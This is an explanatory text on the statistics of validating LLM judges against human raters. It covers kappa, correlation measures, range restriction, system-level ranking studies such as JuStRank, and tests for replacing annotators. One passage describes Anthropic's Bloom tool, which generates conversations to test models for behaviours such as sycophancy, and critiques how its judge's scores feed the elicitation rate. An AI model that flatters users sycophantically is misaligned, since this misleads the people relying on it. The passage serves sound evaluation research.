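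Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average weighted disagreement to the average expected by chance. If the weights are squared differences, the judge in the example has an observed disagreement of 4 and an expected disagreement of 8, so weighted kappa is 0.5, the same as Lin's coefficient. The two are equal for any data if the variances in Lin's coefficient are calculated by dividing by n rather than n − 1. If the weights are simple differences, weighted kappa falls to 0.14, and ordinary kappa, which treats every mismatch alike, is −0.14. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which weights it used.

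Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a real case of high correlation with low agreement. They compared six judges with human raters on legal search at Bloomberg, using a scale from 1 to 4. Three of the six show the pattern:

| Judge | Exact match | Cohen's kappa | Spearman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

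LLaMA2-70B ranks second of the six judges on Spearman's rho but last on exact match, where it does about as well as picking one of the four scores at random. A judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh would produce this pattern, although the coefficients don't show which. Such a judge may still be useful, because if its error is stable, researchers can estimate it from a few human scores and subtract it. This kind of adjustment can't help a judge that puts the answers in the wrong order.

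### Five names for one number

If the verdicts are yes or no, or "first" or "second" without ties, the Pearson, Spearman, Kendall's tau-b, phi and Matthews correlation coefficients are identical. Rao and Callison-Burch set out the proof. For example, on 100 pairs, Judge Two, the judge that leans towards the first position, and people both preferred the first answer in 45 and the second in 35. Only people preferred the first answer in 5, and only Judge Two did in 15. "First" can be coded as 1 and "second" as 0.

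- **Pearson.** The covariance is the share of pairs where both chose "first" minus the product of the two label rates, or 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The standard deviations are √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50 and √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so r = 0.15 / (0.50 × 0.49) = 0.612.
- **Spearman.** Tied items share their average rank. Judge Two's 40 "second" verdicts all get rank 20.5 and its 60 "first" verdicts all get rank 70.5. The ranks are the original zeros and ones multiplied by 50 and shifted, which Pearson's r ignores, so the result is again 0.612.
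- **Kendall's tau-b.** This version of tau allows for ties. Judge Two and people order two items the same way when one item comes from the 45 and the other from the 35, which gives 45 × 35 = 1,575 combinations. They order 5 × 15 = 75 in opposite ways. People distinguish 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations and Judge Two 60 × 40 = 2,400. Tau-b is (1,575 − 75) / √(2,500 × 2,400) = 0.612.
- **Phi and Matthews.** Both names refer to this last formula, applied to a 2x2 table.

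A paper that reports 0.61 for all five coefficients has only one piece of evidence. The coefficients are equal only if both raters use both labels, and only for the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties. The original version divides by all 4,950 pairs of items and gives 0.30 for the same verdicts. The equality also fails once tie verdicts or abstentions add a third label. If we code these as one half, a rater's ranks are evenly spaced, like the codes, only when that rater uses the two outer labels equally often.

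### Why kappa never exceeds phi

Judge Two has a phi of 0.612 and a kappa of 0.600. Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa is never larger than phi in size, and a little algebra explains the gap. Both coefficients have the same numerator, 45 × 35 − 5 × 15 = 1,500. Their denominators average two products in different ways:

A = people's "first" × judge's "second" = 50 × 40 = 2,000

B = judge's "first" × people's "second" = 60 × 50 = 3,000

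kappa = 1,500 / ((A + B) / 2) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.600

phi = 1,500 / √(A × B) = 1,500 / 2,449 = 0.612

Kappa divides by the arithmetic mean of A and B, and phi divides by their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is larger than the geometric mean unless the numbers are equal, and A equals B only when the judge and people use "first" equally often. Judge One and people do, so its kappa and phi are both 0.600. The position-biased Judge Two therefore has a slightly higher correlation with people than Judge One, at the same raw agreement.

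The gap between kappa and phi grows with the mismatch in label rates. In an earlier example, people approved 60 of 100 answers, Judge Five approved 70, and Judge Six approved 30. Kappa and phi are 0.130 and 0.134 for Judge Five, but 0.26 and 0.31 for Judge Six. Comparing the label rates is a more direct way to detect a mismatch, and it also shows which label the judge overuses. The gap doesn't show that, and it shrinks to nothing as the correlation approaches zero, even when the label rates differ.

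### Restricted range and tied scores

For graded scores, the correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If s is the standard deviation of the human scores, the correlation is:

r = s / √(s² + 1)

The judge has a correlation of 0.89 on a mixed set of answers with s = 2, but 0.45 on a set of uniformly good answers with s = 0.5. The judge's errors are the same size on both sets. The correlation is lower on the second because its answers vary less in quality, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Random error in the human scores also lowers the correlation.

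In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the writing of 32 models on 100 tasks. The average correlation between two judges was 0.81 on texts by base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and 0.76 on texts by models trained to reason at length. Song and colleagues conclude that judges rely on surface features, which let them identify bad writing but not the best writing. Restricted range could also explain the difference. Base models sometimes produce incoherent text, so their outputs probably vary more in quality, and this alone would raise the correlation.

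Ties cause a different problem. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that one judge may use all five scores on a five-point scale while another uses only three. Suppose people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The judge identifies the best answer but ties six of the ten pairs. Its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the human scores are both 0.71. Kendall's tau is 0.40 if we divide by all ten pairs and 0.63 in the tie-corrected version. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs, is 1.

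### Pooling answers from several systems

Researchers often pool answers from several systems and compute a single correlation between judge scores and human scores. A judge can then achieve a high correlation just by giving the better system's answers higher scores. In this example, system X is weak and system Y is strong, and each has four answers.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |
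| Judge's scores | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |
| Pearson within the system | 0 | 0 |

Within each system, the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores. Across all eight answers, Pearson's r is 0.90 and Spearman's rho is 0.80. The covariance comes entirely from the difference between the two systems' averages, which is 3 points in both the judge's scores and the human scores.

A developer could still use a judge like this to learn that Y beats X, but it would be useless for picking the best of several answers from one system. Pooling can also understate how well a judge agrees with humans. If a judge ranks the answers within each system perfectly but scores every answer from Y three points too low, the pooled correlation will be much lower than the correlation within either system. Computing the correlation separately for each system and averaging the results avoids both problems.

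### Item-level and system-level correlation

An item-level correlation compares scores for individual answers. A system-level correlation first averages each system's scores over many prompts, then compares the judge's averages, or the ranking they produce, with the human ones. The two can differ widely. Song and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.99 between judges on the 32 models' mean scores, but an average Pearson correlation of only 0.72 on individual texts by the same model. An intraclass correlation, which penalises differences in level much as Lin's coefficient does, was 0.67. All three figures measure agreement among judges, so they don't show that any judge agrees with people. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites earlier work on conversational systems in which the system-level correlation was perfect but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

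System-level correlations tend to be higher than answer-level ones because averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove a bias towards particular systems. Suppose the systems' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and answers within a system have a standard deviation of 1. Two judges make random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on each answer, and one of them also adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each system's scores, which varies across systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each judge scores 400 answers per system, which reduces the random error in an average to 2 / √400 = 0.1.

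| | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Item-level correlation | √(1.25 / 5.25) = 0.49 | √(1.25 / 5.50) = 0.48 |
| System-level correlation | √(0.25 / 0.26) = 0.98 | √(0.25 / 0.51) = 0.70 |

Each fraction is the variance of the human scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The two judges would look almost the same in an item-level check, but one ranks systems almost perfectly and the other makes serious mistakes. Scoring more answers would not help the biased judge, whose system-level correlation can't rise above 0.71.

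Such biases can reverse a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems, including some that used language models to order their results and artificial ones that degraded the ideal order by a known amount. People ranked a selected group of the artificial systems above all the language-model systems, while language-model judges ranked every system in that group below them.

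### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, a paper from IBM Research that appeared at a major conference in 2025, made the first large comparison of judges as rankers of systems. They took the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts and had 48 judges score them, which produced 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways:

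- give a score from 0 to 100
- choose a label from "very bad" to "very good"
- answer yes or no to whether the response is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- compare the response with one from an older GPT-4 model

Gera and colleagues ranked the systems by each judge's scores and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's voters. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B when asked to choose labels, reached 0.83, which means it ordered about 91% of system pairs as voters did. GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, both reached 0.82. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because each is the model's best result over several prompts and ways of averaging, selected using the same human ranking it was scored against. The prompting method mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score or a label worked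 better than asking for a comparison, except with GPT-4o.

The study also found that judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench, the set of chosen and rejected answers described earlier, were not always better at ranking systems. This fits the arithmetic above but is not a clean test of it, because the language models had somewhat different prompts on the two benchmarks, and developers of newer reward models may have tuned them to RewardBench.

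Gera and colleagues then measured how often the judges preferred each system to each of the others. Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems, a tendency the paper calls decisiveness. Where voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. This may happen because judges recognise the style of strong systems, or because voters' tastes differ, which pulls human win rates towards 50%. More decisive judges tended to rank systems more like humans did, with a correlation of 0.55 between decisiveness and tau.

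Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank systems less accurately, with a correlation of −0.56. Many judges shared the same biases. Most of them favoured a model called Athene-70B, often enough to rank it first. Their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, although human voters placed it 27th. A panel of judges would not remove errors that its members share.

The main weakness of JuStRank is that its human ranking is based on different prompts and answers from those the judges scored. Chatbot Arena did not release the prompts and answers behind the human ranking, so Gera and colleagues could not check whether judges and people agreed on the same individual answers. They assume that the two sets of prompts are similar enough to compare the rankings.

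### A 2026 test on the same items

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured agreement on individual battles and on system rankings, using the same items. Five judges compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles that already had human votes, covering nine systems. As Han and Kim had predicted in their preregistration, agreement on individual battles was weak, with a median kappa below 0.6. They had also predicted that the judges would rank the systems well, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, but the median tau did not exceed that threshold.

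| Judge | Kappa on battles | Tau with human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agree with voters, because Han and Kim excluded battles that voters had called a tie but let the judges declare ties. Every tie from a judge therefore counts as a disagreement. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, the published kappas and tie rates imply that, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite matched the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%.

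Among these five judges, those that agreed best with individual votes also ranked the systems best. JuStRank found a different pattern, but this sample is too small to settle the question. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The two smaller models in the upper rows agreed with voters more than the larger Claude models did, but their verdicts were not necessarily more correct.

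Some of the errors were systematic. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters ranked it seventh. The rankings alone could not show that the errors were systematic. When Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie rates and agreement rates but randomly placed errors, every real judge's tau fell within the range of simulated taus. With only nine systems, a tau of 0.67 could result from either biased or merely noisy judging.

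### The uncertainty of a system-level figure

The sample size of a system-level correlation is the number of systems. A judge that has scored 500 answers from each of ten systems still supplies only ten data points. The usual way to get an interval for Pearson's r is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.90 and ten systems, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1 / √7 = 0.38. The 95% interval for z is 0.73 to 2.21, which converts to 0.62 to 0.98 for r.

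| Number of systems | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 |
|---:|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 63 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

These intervals assume that the systems are a random sample with roughly normal scores, and they are only approximate for rank correlations. Some published intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of systems. Han and Kim give 0.56 to 0.72 for their median tau, but they resampled the battles and kept the same nine systems, so their interval shows only how much the median might change with new votes on those systems. It would be wider if it also covered a new set of systems.

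*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with human scores for five models' interpretations of excerpts from teacher interviews. The judge's scores followed the broad trend in the human scores across models but differed in size, and the judge often misjudged interpretations of individual excerpts. Han, Shin and colleagues recommend using the judge to screen out weak models, but even this is tentative because the study had only five models and 12 human-rated responses for each.

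A wide range of systems also inflates the correlation, for the same reason that a wide range of answers does. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the Kendall correlations between popular automatic benchmarks and Chatbot Arena using only pairs of systems with similar scores. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each system with a reference model, tau was 0.869 over all pairs but 0.196 over pairs less than 2 points apart. This means that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena agreed on the order of about 93% of all pairs, but only about 60% of the close ones. Xu and colleagues chose 2 points because recent papers typically report improvements of that size. The human ranking is also less certain for close systems, so the judge may not be responsible for the whole drop.

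An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), found that most of GPT-4's correlations with human evaluations exceeded 0.9 over 12 systems, and concluded that such tests had become too easy. It also computed correlations over four neighbouring systems at a time, which makes the test harder. But as the table shows, a correlation over four systems is almost uninformative. Pooling all the close pairs in a large collection of systems, as Xu and colleagues do, is a better way to test a judge on small differences.

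### A safety test with a cut-off

Safety researchers also validate judges by correlation. In 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and generates conversations that test whether a model shows it. Claude Opus 4.1 scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Anthropic compared the judge's scores with human scores for 40 conversations and found a Spearman correlation of 0.86. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92 if the conversations are independent.

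This is good evidence that the judge ranks conversations roughly as people do. But the 40 conversations covered several behaviours, so part of the correlation may come from differences between behaviours, as in the example with systems X and Y.

The correlation also says little about Bloom's headline result, the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Suppose a judge scores every conversation exactly one point higher than a person would, so that its correlation with people is a perfect 1. Two models each have 100 conversations, none of which the person scored 10:

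| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person's score is 7 or more | 10 | 15 |
| Person's score is 6 | 20 | 5 |
| Elicitation rate by the person's scores | 10% | 15% |
| Elicitation rate by the judge's scores | 30% | 20% |

The judge triples Model P's elicitation rate and reverses the order of the two models. Anthropic's error bars would not reflect this error, because they show only how much the results vary over three repetitions, and a constant error is the same in each. A 2x2 table comparing which side of the cut-off the judge and people place each conversation on would test the elicitation rate directly.

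## Disagreement among the humans and what it does to the comparison

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so even the best judge cannot match every human label. Researchers usually allow for this by measuring how often two people agree on the same items and comparing that rate with how often the judge agrees with people. Matching or exceeding the human rate doesn't show that a judge is as good as or better than a person, because a judge can exceed it just by siding with the majority, as the first section showed.

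### Two annotators, and one annotator with the best judge

Let p again be a pair's item preference rate, the share of people who would prefer its first answer. The derivation of kappa as a share of variance used the agreement between two random people, which over a whole dataset is:

agreement between two annotators = mean of p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that picks the first answer matches a random annotator with probability p, and one that picks the second matches with probability 1 − p. It does best by always picking the more popular answer:

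best judge's agreement with one annotator = mean of the larger of p and 1 − p

The table applies both formulas to datasets in which people split the same way on every pair.

| Split on every pair | Two annotators | Best judge and one annotator |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% |
| 75/25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |

If m is the majority's share, the gap between the last two columns is (2m − 1)(1 − m), which peaks at 12.5 points for a 75/25 split. Human–human agreement is therefore not a ceiling for judges, as Richie and colleagues argued from simulations in 2022. Exceeding it doesn't show superhuman judgement, because a judge can do so just by predicting fairly well which answer most people prefer. For example, on pairs that split 90/10, a judge that picks the less popular answer 6% of the time still agrees with annotators about 85%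 of the time, while annotators agree with each other 82% of the time.

Human–human agreement can equal the ceiling in one special case. Suppose people are unanimous on 64% of pairs and evenly split on the other 36%. Two annotators agree on 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of pairs, as they do when every pair splits 90/10, but the best judge also reaches only 82%. If A is the agreement between two annotators, the best judge's agreement can lie anywhere between these limits:

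A ≤ best judge's agreement ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The upper limit applies when votes split in the same proportion on every pair. On MT-Bench's first turn, with ties dropped, people agree with each other 81% of the time, so the best possible judge would agree with them between 81% and 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% falls within that range, so it could be above or below what the best judge would achieve on a larger sample of votes. Collecting several votes on each pair would narrow the range by showing whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated on a few pairs.

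### A majority vote as the reference

Many studies compare the judge with the majority vote of several annotators, which is less noisy than a single vote. If a share m of people prefer the more popular answer, it wins a vote of three annotators with probability m²(3 − 2m), which is 97% for a 90/10 split and 78% for a 70/30 split. The human baseline then also has to be an annotator's agreement with the majority, which depends on whether the annotator's own vote counts towards that majority.

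| Comparison | 90/10 on every pair | 70/30 on every pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two annotators | 82% | 58% |
| A new annotator and the majority of three | 88% | 61% |
| One of the three and their own majority | 91% | 79% |
| Best judge and the majority of three | 97% | 78% |

Comparing the last row with the first makes a judge look 15 to 20 points better than people, but much of that lead comes from the cleaner reference. Comparing the last row with the third favors people instead, because each of the three annotators helps decide the majority. At a 70/30 split, that is enough to put them ahead of the best possible judge. The second row is the fair baseline, and researchers can measure it by comparing each annotator with a majority of other people.

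The argument-quality study in the first section compared a judge's 72% agreement with the majority to the 56% agreement between two participants. If participants chose between two options, a new participant could have matched the majority up to 67% of the time, so the judge's lead over a fair baseline may have been as small as five points.

### Human agreement as a pass mark

In *Judge's Verdict*, the study of 54 judges described earlier, Han and colleagues turn human–human agreement into a two-stage test. The three annotators rated each answer as wrong, partly right or right. To pass the first stage, a judge needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. A judge that is consistently too harsh can still pass this stage, so the second uses Cohen's kappa.

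The second stage computes the judge's average kappa with the three annotators and compares it with the average among the annotators themselves, 0.801:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent, and the other nine failed.

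The study suggests that a super-consistent judge might be either more reliable than people or oversimplifying. A simpler reading, based on the best-judge formula, is that the judge sides with the majority slightly more often than an individual annotator does. If there were two equally common labels and every item had the same split, the best judge's kappa with one annotator would be the square root of the human kappa, or √0.801 ≈ 0.89. The study used three labels, so this is only a rough guide, but its highest kappa, 0.813, is probably not close to the limit.

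The boundary between the groups is also not very informative. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Bagel-34B, with a kappa of 0.804, counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counts as human-like. The z-scores don't quite follow the published formula. One Qwen model has a z-score of −0.04 with a kappa of 0.780, which is 0.02 below the stated human average. Han and colleagues write that the human average varies with the judge in the group, so it probably includes the annotators' kappas with the judge.

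### Correcting for errors in the labels

If each pair has a correct verdict and annotators sometimes miss it, we can estimate how often the judge is right from how often it agrees with them. Suppose the judge is right with probability a and an annotator with probability r. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Solving for a gives the correction:

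a = (agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

The annotators' accuracy r is usually unknown, but two annotators who err independently at the same rate agree with probability A = r² + (1 − r)². If they are right more often than not:

r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For example, if annotators agree with each other on 82% of pairs, r is 0.90. A judge that agrees with them on 74% then has an estimated accuracy of (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 80%. The annotators' errors account for the six-point difference.

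The correction also magnifies sampling error by 1 / (2r − 1). With annotators who are right 70% of the time, a margin of ±3.5 points around the raw agreement becomes almost ±9 points around the corrected accuracy. An estimate above 100% results from either sampling error or a violated assumption, because a judge whose errors are independent of the annotators' cannot agree with them more often than they are right.

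Errors are not independent when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose the annotators and the judge all get the same half of the pairs right, while on the other half annotators are right 70% of the time and the judge 60%. The judge's true accuracy is 80%, but the correction gives 85%, because errors that cluster on the same hard pairs raise agreement, which inflates the estimate.

A bias shared by annotators does more damage than independent errors. Suppose that in 10 of 100 pairs the wrong answer is long and confident, and every annotator prefers it. On the other 90 pairs, each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. Two automated judges are each right on 80% of those 90 pairs, but on the remaining 10, one always picks the long answer and the other never does.

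| | Judge that shares the bias | Judge without the bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with one annotator | 77% | 67% |
| Corrected estimate of accuracy | 82% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 72% | 82% |

The annotators agree with each other on 84% of pairs, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 91%, when it is really 81%. The correction then raises the biased judge's score further above the truth and leaves the better judge 12 points behind. More annotators with the same bias would not help. Researchers need a reference without the bias, such as expert fact-checks or pairs matched for length.

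If the correct answer is whichever one most people prefer, the same formulas estimate how often the judge picks that answer, provided that the majority is the same size on every pair.

### Clear items and disputed items

Averaging over clear and disputed items can hide serious errors. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits several datasets by how much the annotators agreed. In one of them, MNLI, five people decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common label became its verdict. The table gives results for about 10,000 pairs.

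| Annotators who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha, among annotators | Alpha, judge and majority | Annotators matching the majority | Judge matching the majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |

Overall, the judge looks slightly better than the annotators on Krippendorff's alpha (0.72 against 0.70), but it does much worse than they do on unanimous items and much better on disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the judge only appears close to the human majority because the labels are noisy.

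Part of this pattern follows from sorting the items by how many annotators agreed. Annotators agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, so no judge could beat them there. When four of five annotators choose the same label, only six of the ten possible pairs agree, however skilled the annotators are. The judge's alpha also compares the judge with the majority label, while the annotators' alpha compares individuals with one another. The last two columns compare both with the majority and show the annotators ahead, 88% to 82%, though each annotator has an advantage because their own vote counts toward that majority.

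The judge's 89% agreement with annotators on unanimous items is more informative. It contradicted all five people on the other 11%, and on 20% of unanimous items in SNLI, a similar dataset. Random disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain those errors, so a developer can learn more from reading them than from the overall coefficient.

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a judge that labels at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third label must match one of them, so the random judge agrees with each person half the time. If the people disagree on more than half the items in a set, the random judge looks better than they do because it agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Two people who guessed independently would agree on about half the items, so this problem mainly affects subsets that researchers have selected for disagreement.

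For ratings that depend on taste, the paper proposes binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, a metric that doesn't assume a single correct label. Researchers group items by their median human rating or, for preference pairs, by the most common human verdict. Within each group, they pool the human ratings into one distribution and the judge's ratings into another, then compute the divergence between the two. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The final score is the average across groups, weighted by group size.

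On the coherence of summaries, Mistral Large's ratings had a divergence of 0.36 from the human ratings and Claude 3 Sonnet's had 0.51, so Mistral's were distributed more like people's. But a chart of the same data showed that Mistral almost never gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human rating of 5.

Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can hide mistakes on individual items. Suppose three people all prefer the first answer in one pair and split two to one for the first answer in another. A judge whose votes split two to one for the first answer in the first pair, and all favor the first answer in the second, would have a divergence of 0. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on unanimous items.

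### Items with several defensible ratings

One person can also find two labels defensible. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this to ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, and vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Asking for a single label then forces people to choose between options they consider equally reasonable.

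*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with response sets, in which raters mark every option they find reasonable. The two methods can give different results even when a judge's response sets match those of human raters. Suppose 30% of people find only "toxic" reasonable for a comment, 40% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% would accept either. If that last group answers "not toxic" when forced to choose, the vote is 30% "toxic" to 70% "not toxic". A judge with the same mix of response sets that answers "toxic" in those cases would produce 60% "toxic" to 40% "not toxic". The majority labels differ, so the judge is scored as disagreeing with people only because it chooses differently when either label is acceptable.

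Forced choices don't show how many people would accept either label. Suppose 30% of people choose "toxic" for a comment and 70% choose "not toxic". If 30% would accept only "toxic" and another 30% would accept either label but chose "not toxic", then 60% would accept "toxic". If everyone would accept only the label they chose, just 30% would. A platform that removes comments if at least half of people could reasonably call them toxic should remove the comment in the first case and keep it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover raters' response sets, meaning all the labels they would accept, from forced choices only when the options cover every combination that raters might want, for example by adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no".

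In simulations, a rating task with complete options and one rating per item worked as well for selecting judges as a task with incomplete options and three ratings per item. Random mistakes by raters mattered less for choosing a judge than forced choices did, because the mistakes affected all judges' scores similarly.

They then tested five judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how many raters who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. The table shows how often the chosen judge would agree with people on whether to remove a comment, using the 50% rule above.

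| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If the assumed share is 30%, the usual method picks a judge about a third worse than the best one. At 0%, however, the usual method picks the best judge, and the response-set metric picks one that almost always makes the wrong decision. The case study therefore shows that the choice of metric can matter greatly, but not which metric was right for these comments, because nobody measured the share.

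The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports a broader test covering 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller. Researchers can check whether their own task has this problem by collecting response sets for a sample of items.

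### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who wants to replace annotators needs a yes-or-no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three annotators and, in their view, only 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded annotator.
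2. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and those on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The two shares are their advantage probabilities.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The paper suggests 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
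4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's advantage probability exceeds the annotator's minus ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives.
6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge does better than an excluded annotator on 20 of 100 items, does worse on 25 and ties on 55. The judge's advantage probability is 75% and the annotator's is 80%. With ε = 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.067 = −2.2, with a p-value of 0.014. If comparisons with the other two annotators give similar figures, the judge passes. With ε = 0.1, the statistic is −0.7 and the judge fails. Passing therefore means that the judge is not worse than a person by more than a margin, ε, that the researcher chooses.

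Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The four models they examined more closely passed in almost every case when ε was above 0.3 and failed in almost every case when it was below 0.05. Because the outcome depends so much on the allowance ε, researchers should justify their choice of it before seeing the results.

A judge can also fail because the sample is too small, not only because it judges badly. GPT-4o had an average advantage probability of 0.77 on both MT-Bench and a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, with the same ε. It beat none of the three annotators on MT-Bench but three of the four on the other dataset. One likely reason is that MT-Bench had about 82 items per annotator, while the other dataset had 640.

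Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label has an advantage probability of 1, so their test favors the same strategy as the best-judge formula. A judge can also score well by favoring the label that is most common overall. On the factual consistency of summaries, annotators gave the top score 89% of the time, and the small model Mistral 7B passed with an advantage probability of 0.87 because its scores were similarly skewed. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and had advantage probabilities around 0.45. They suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

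### A test for changing groups of annotators

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with named individuals, so it needs many labels from each of them. Preference data often come from large crowds whose members each contribute only a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the human panel. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%, so if human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within this margin.

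In simulations with known true labels, judges less noisy than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Noisier judges passed less than 5% of the time. That remained true when the simulated judge and annotators shared a bias, but Omar and colleagues describe shared bias as a limitation of any test that relies on human labels. A judge that passes may have less random error than people but still share their biases.

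The real-world tests covered 18 models and 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), but choosing the best prompt gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. One image dataset also had reference labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

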